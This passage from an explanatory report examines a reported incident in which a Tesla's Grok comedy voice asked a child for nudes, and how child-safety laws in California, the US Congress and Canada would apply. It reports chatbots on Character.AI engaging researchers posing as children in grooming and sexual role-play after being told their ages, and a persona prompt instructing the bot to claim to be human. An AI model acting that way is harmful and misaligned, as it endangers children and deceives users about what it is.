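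Ordinary product development therefore explains nearly everything in the release notes, with the possible exception of Gork's absence from the British list. The timing doesn't show whether the incident led to that absence, because Tesla updates its cars so often that some change was bound to follow. The date Gork left Canadian and American cars, if it did, would be much better evidence. If the voice disappeared from those cars in late October or November 2025 but stayed in the phone app, that would suggest fairly strongly that Nasser's complaint was the reason.

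A real correction could also be missing from the release notes. xAI processes the conversations, so it can probably rewrite Gork's instructions or add a filter on its own servers without updating the car. It may have done so the week after CBC called. Owners would have no way of knowing, so a parent who had heard about the incident would still have to decide whether to trust the voice.

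## Whether companion chatbots should be open to children in cars

A general rule about children and chatbots would spare parents from judging each voice. Campaigners, lawmakers and policy analysts disagree about what that rule should be, and most of them are thinking of phones rather than cars.

### Three positions

Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that later tested Kids Mode, says nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, which are built to hold personal, human-like conversations over time. It took this position in *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025), after testing Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar products with a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (2025) reported that the bots engaged in sexual role-play with users of any age. The experts behind the tests also worried that young children struggle to tell fantasy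 from reality, and that teenagers may use companions to avoid the difficulties of real relationships. The nonprofit's later assessment of Grok is consistent with its position.

The California state senator Stephen Padilla has taken a middle position. His second law on the subject, described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies allow children to use their chatbots if they check ages and start children on protective settings that only a parent can change. A company that doesn't want to check ages can instead give every user the children's protections.

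Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, would leave more to parents. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose favours parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose considers age verification and blanket bans failed ideas from social media policy, and argues that bans cut children off from useful tools.

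Closing companion chatbots to children in cars would also take away a modest help that parents may value on long drives. Wiltshire (2026), in *Tesla's Grok is the best AI assistant I've ever used*, a March review for the British car site Carwow, found that Grok's storytelling and children's trivia modes worked "reasonably well to keep younger passengers occupied".

Wiltshire also mentions a comedy voice "who's meant to sound stoned". This sounds a lot like Gork, which was missing from the list of British voices published a month earlier. If it was Gork, xAI had not withdrawn the voice everywhere after Nasser's complaint, and a child looking for a story could still have found it.

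The three positions partly address different harms. Much of the argument for a ban concerns attachment, which builds up over weeks of private conversation. Nasser's son was arguing about soccer in front of his family, and nobody has suggested that he was becoming dependent on Gork. In a case like his, the argument has to rest on sexual content and the claim that companies can't reliably keep it from children.

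### The Character.AI test

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, supports that claim with figures. Adult researchers posing as children logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation on Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. They classed 296 of these as grooming and sexual exploitation.

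The researchers made up five children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten popular bots likely to appeal to each. They talked to every bot for 15 minutes and told it the child's age within the first five minutes. Then they dropped the bots that only echoed the user or gave cursory answers, and had longer conversations with the remaining 26. All the grooming conversations involved bots playing adults, and the behaviour ranged from flirting to simulated sexual acts.

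The total depends heavily on how instances were counted. Each harmful reply counted as one instance, so a single role-play could add many. The researchers also raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. In one published example, the supposed 12-year-old told a bot playing a 21-year-old that she was ready to take things further. This is a reasonable way to test safeguards, since real children test limits too, but it doesn't measure how likely a child who starts an ordinary conversation is to encounter sexual content.

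The researchers' figure for Character.AI gives even less idea of the risk in a Tesla. Character.AI had millions of user-made characters, including romantic ones that the researchers sought out, while a Tesla offers a short menu from one company. The researchers also held long conversations in private browser windows, whereas a family in a car mostly has short ones that everyone can hear. Estimating the risk in Teslas would require a sample of ordinary conversations between children and Grok, including the harmless ones.

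Character.AI's bots had two indications that the user was a child, the account and the child's own statement, and many carried on regardless. Age checks in cars therefore won't be enough to protect children if the chatbot doesn't change its behaviour for users identified as children.

### What a car changes

A phone usually belongs to one person, so its owner's age is a fair guess at the user's, but anyone in a car can talk to its chatbot. An account identifies only the person who signed in, if anyone did. Even if Nasser had proved her age with a passport, her son could still have talked to Gork on the way home from school.

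A parent who chooses a car's chatbot settings may also be choosing for other families' children. The settings in Nasser's car applied to her daughter's 10-year-old friend, whose parents had no say in them and may not have known that the car had a chatbot. Ambrose's approach assumes that parents are choosing for their own children.

One advantage of the car is that an adult can hear a chatbot's remark that a child using headphones in a bedroom might never mention. But a driver can't safely study a menu of chatbot voices in traffic.

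In a driverless Tesla, an adult passenger could supervise a child properly because they wouldn't have to watch the road. A child travelling alone would have no supervision, so the service's minimum age for riding alone would in effect become its chatbot's age limit. If a robotaxi company accepts unaccompanied 14-year-olds, any chatbot on board needs to be suitable for a 14-year-old to use unsupervised.

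All this favours a child-safe default for the whole car, with the crude voices and adult modes locked behind a PIN. The car would not need to work out who was speaking, and the children's stories would remain available. Tesla already uses a PIN for its Parental Controls. The lock would have to come back on at the start of each drive, because otherwise an adult who unlocked Gork on one drive would leave it open to children on the next. The lock would not protect children if the default voice also made sexual remarks, so xAI would still have to test that voice.

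### California's two laws

The governor signed Padilla's first law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on 13 October 2025, within days of Nasser's drive. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the law would take effect on 1 January 2026. It covers users in California, so it could not have applied in Toronto, but the same conversation in Los Angeles a few months later would have been a good test of it.

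Under this law, a companion chatbot has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features. Grok meets the first two requirements. Gork probably meets the third, because it banters and flirts, and its published prompt includes an instruction to claim to be a real person.

The last requirement is the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Wiltshire found that Grok in the car remembered nothing from one session to the next, which is evidence against Grok meeting it. But Tesla lets signed-in users sync their history, and a lonely driver could return to the same character every day. Grok is also a general-purpose product, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that judgements about what counts as "sustained" may be subjective,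 particularly for such products.

The law excludes some voice assistants, but the exclusion is narrow. It covers a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice command interface, acts as a voice-activated assistant, and neither sustains a relationship nor produces output likely to provoke an emotional response. A smart speaker that sets timers would qualify. A Tesla with Gork probably would not, because a car is not a stand-alone speaker and Gork's insults and flirting seem designed to get a reaction.

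Tesla's description of Grok as "your AI companion" slightly supports this reading. On the same support page, Tesla also says Grok gives accurate answers to a wide range of questions, and a court would presumably look at what Grok can do rather than at a slogan. Still, Tesla would find it awkward to argue that a product it advertises as a companion isn't one. The law more likely than not covers Grok in a Tesla, and because it applies to anyone who makes such a platform available, both Tesla and xAI might be responsible.

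Even so, the law would have done little about the request for nudes. Its specific protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, and the companies would not have known the age of a boy talking in guest mode. The law does not require age verification, although SiliconANGLE reported that it does.

If they had known, they would have had to take reasonable measures to stop Grok from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling him to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The term "sexually explicit conduct" comes from federal criminal law and doesn't cover nudity as such, so a request for nudes might fall outside it. A break reminder every three hours would have made no difference on the drive home from school.

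Operators must disclose to all users, in whatever format they use, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This simpler duty is the most useful one here, because it might have given Nasser a warning in the car that the label "lazy male" did not.

Padilla's second law, SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, deals with the problem of knowledge. It deletes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor but keeps the definition of a companion chatbot. From 1 July 2027, operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. (The old duties may lapse on 1 January, when California laws normally take effect, which would leave a gap of six months.)

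Several of its requirements fit Nasser's case well. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child, or claiming to be human. A request for nudes from a 12-year-old ought to fall under at least one of these, though a lawyer could argue that a joke expresses no romantic interest. Operators must also design controls that parents and children can find and understand, and test them with samples of both groups. Outsiders must be able to report an incident directly to the operator, which would have given Nasser an alternative to posting on TikTok.

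The shared microphone is again the weak point, because the preferred way of determining age relies on signals from an operating system or app store, and in a car those would most likely describe the owner. If Tesla and xAI could treat the owner's age as the user's, the system would have treated Nasser's son as an adult. Giving everyone the children's protections would avoid this, but it would also limit a session to an hour and daily use to two hours unless the operator knew that the user was an adult. Companies may well prefer the age check for that reason.

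### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for minors nationwide. Hawley introduced it on 28 October 2025, around the time Nasser's story reached the news. His office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) announced a unanimous committee vote on 30 April 2026, and the bill went on the Senate calendar on 11 May. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a conflict between the two chambers over other child-safety bills, including some on chatbots, which suggests agreement won't be easy.

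The committee rewrote the part most relevant to this case, and both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). The original made it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it posed a risk of soliciting minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or to create or send images of such conduct. This is close to what Nasser described, although the images would again have had to show more than nudity.

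The committee's version instead covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, erotically describe or simulate it to them, or supply such material. It raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence. But it drops the wording about soliciting images from minors and mentions solicitation only in the offence concerning suicide, self-harm and violence. The sexual offence might therefore not cover a chatbot that asks a child for a picture without describing anything sexual.

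The change may not be final. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), which Rep. Valerie Foushee's office issued on the day of the committee vote, describes the House bill as penalising companies that let minors use companions that "solicit or produce sexual content".

The ban might have covered Gork. The committee's definition includes a chatbot that keeps up a persona and presents itself as a fictional character or sentient being, but only if it does so in a way that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. A few jokes about Messi may not meet that condition. If Gork did qualify, guest mode would have to end, because every user of an AI companion would need an account and proof of adulthood.

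The bill partly addresses shared devices, since a company could not treat someone as an adult merely because that person shared hardware with one. But the checks take place when a user creates an account and periodically afterwards, not whenever a new person speaks, so a child using a parent's verified account would still have access to the chatbot.

### Canada

Canada had no comparable federal law at the time of the incident. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026) listed it at first reading that month, with Parliament due back on 21 September. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details.

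Whether Canada's Bill C-34 covers chatbots in cars depends partly on its definition of a chatbot service, which Sookman (2026) reproduces in *Canada's Bill C-34*. The service must be available on a website or through an application that is publicly accessible in Canada. The newsletter writer arcanistzed argues in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that this doesn't clearly include AI toys and other products where the user talks to a device. Grok in a Tesla fits the definition more easily, since drivers open it from the car's app launcher and anyone can use Grok on the web. A company could still object that software built into a car isn't publicly accessible. The law firm Osler adds in its summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, that regulations could exempt AI systems that serve only specified purposes.

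The definition also requires that people could use the chatbot to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which raises the same question about memory as in California. The duties apply only to services that regulations bring under the law.

If Grok were covered, xAI would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour or face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Neither category clearly includes a chatbot asking a child for nudes. The harmful content provisions cover material that advocates or plans sexual activity between an adult and a child, but they refer to images, writing and audio recordings. A spoken request from a chatbot, which is neither an adult nor a child, does not clearly match that description. The harmful behaviour provisions cover posing as a human, giving advice as a fake professional, manipulating users into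 emotional attachment and encouraging self-harm or serious violence.

Regulations could fill the gap, because the bill lets the government add to the harmful behaviour it covers and set child-protection features for all regulated services. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) says protections for younger users could include a minimum age for accounts, but the planned limit of 16 is for social media. An account limit would not cover a child using guest mode in a parent's car. As introduced, the bill gives clearer grounds for acting against Gork's claim to be a real person than against the request that Nasser says she heard.
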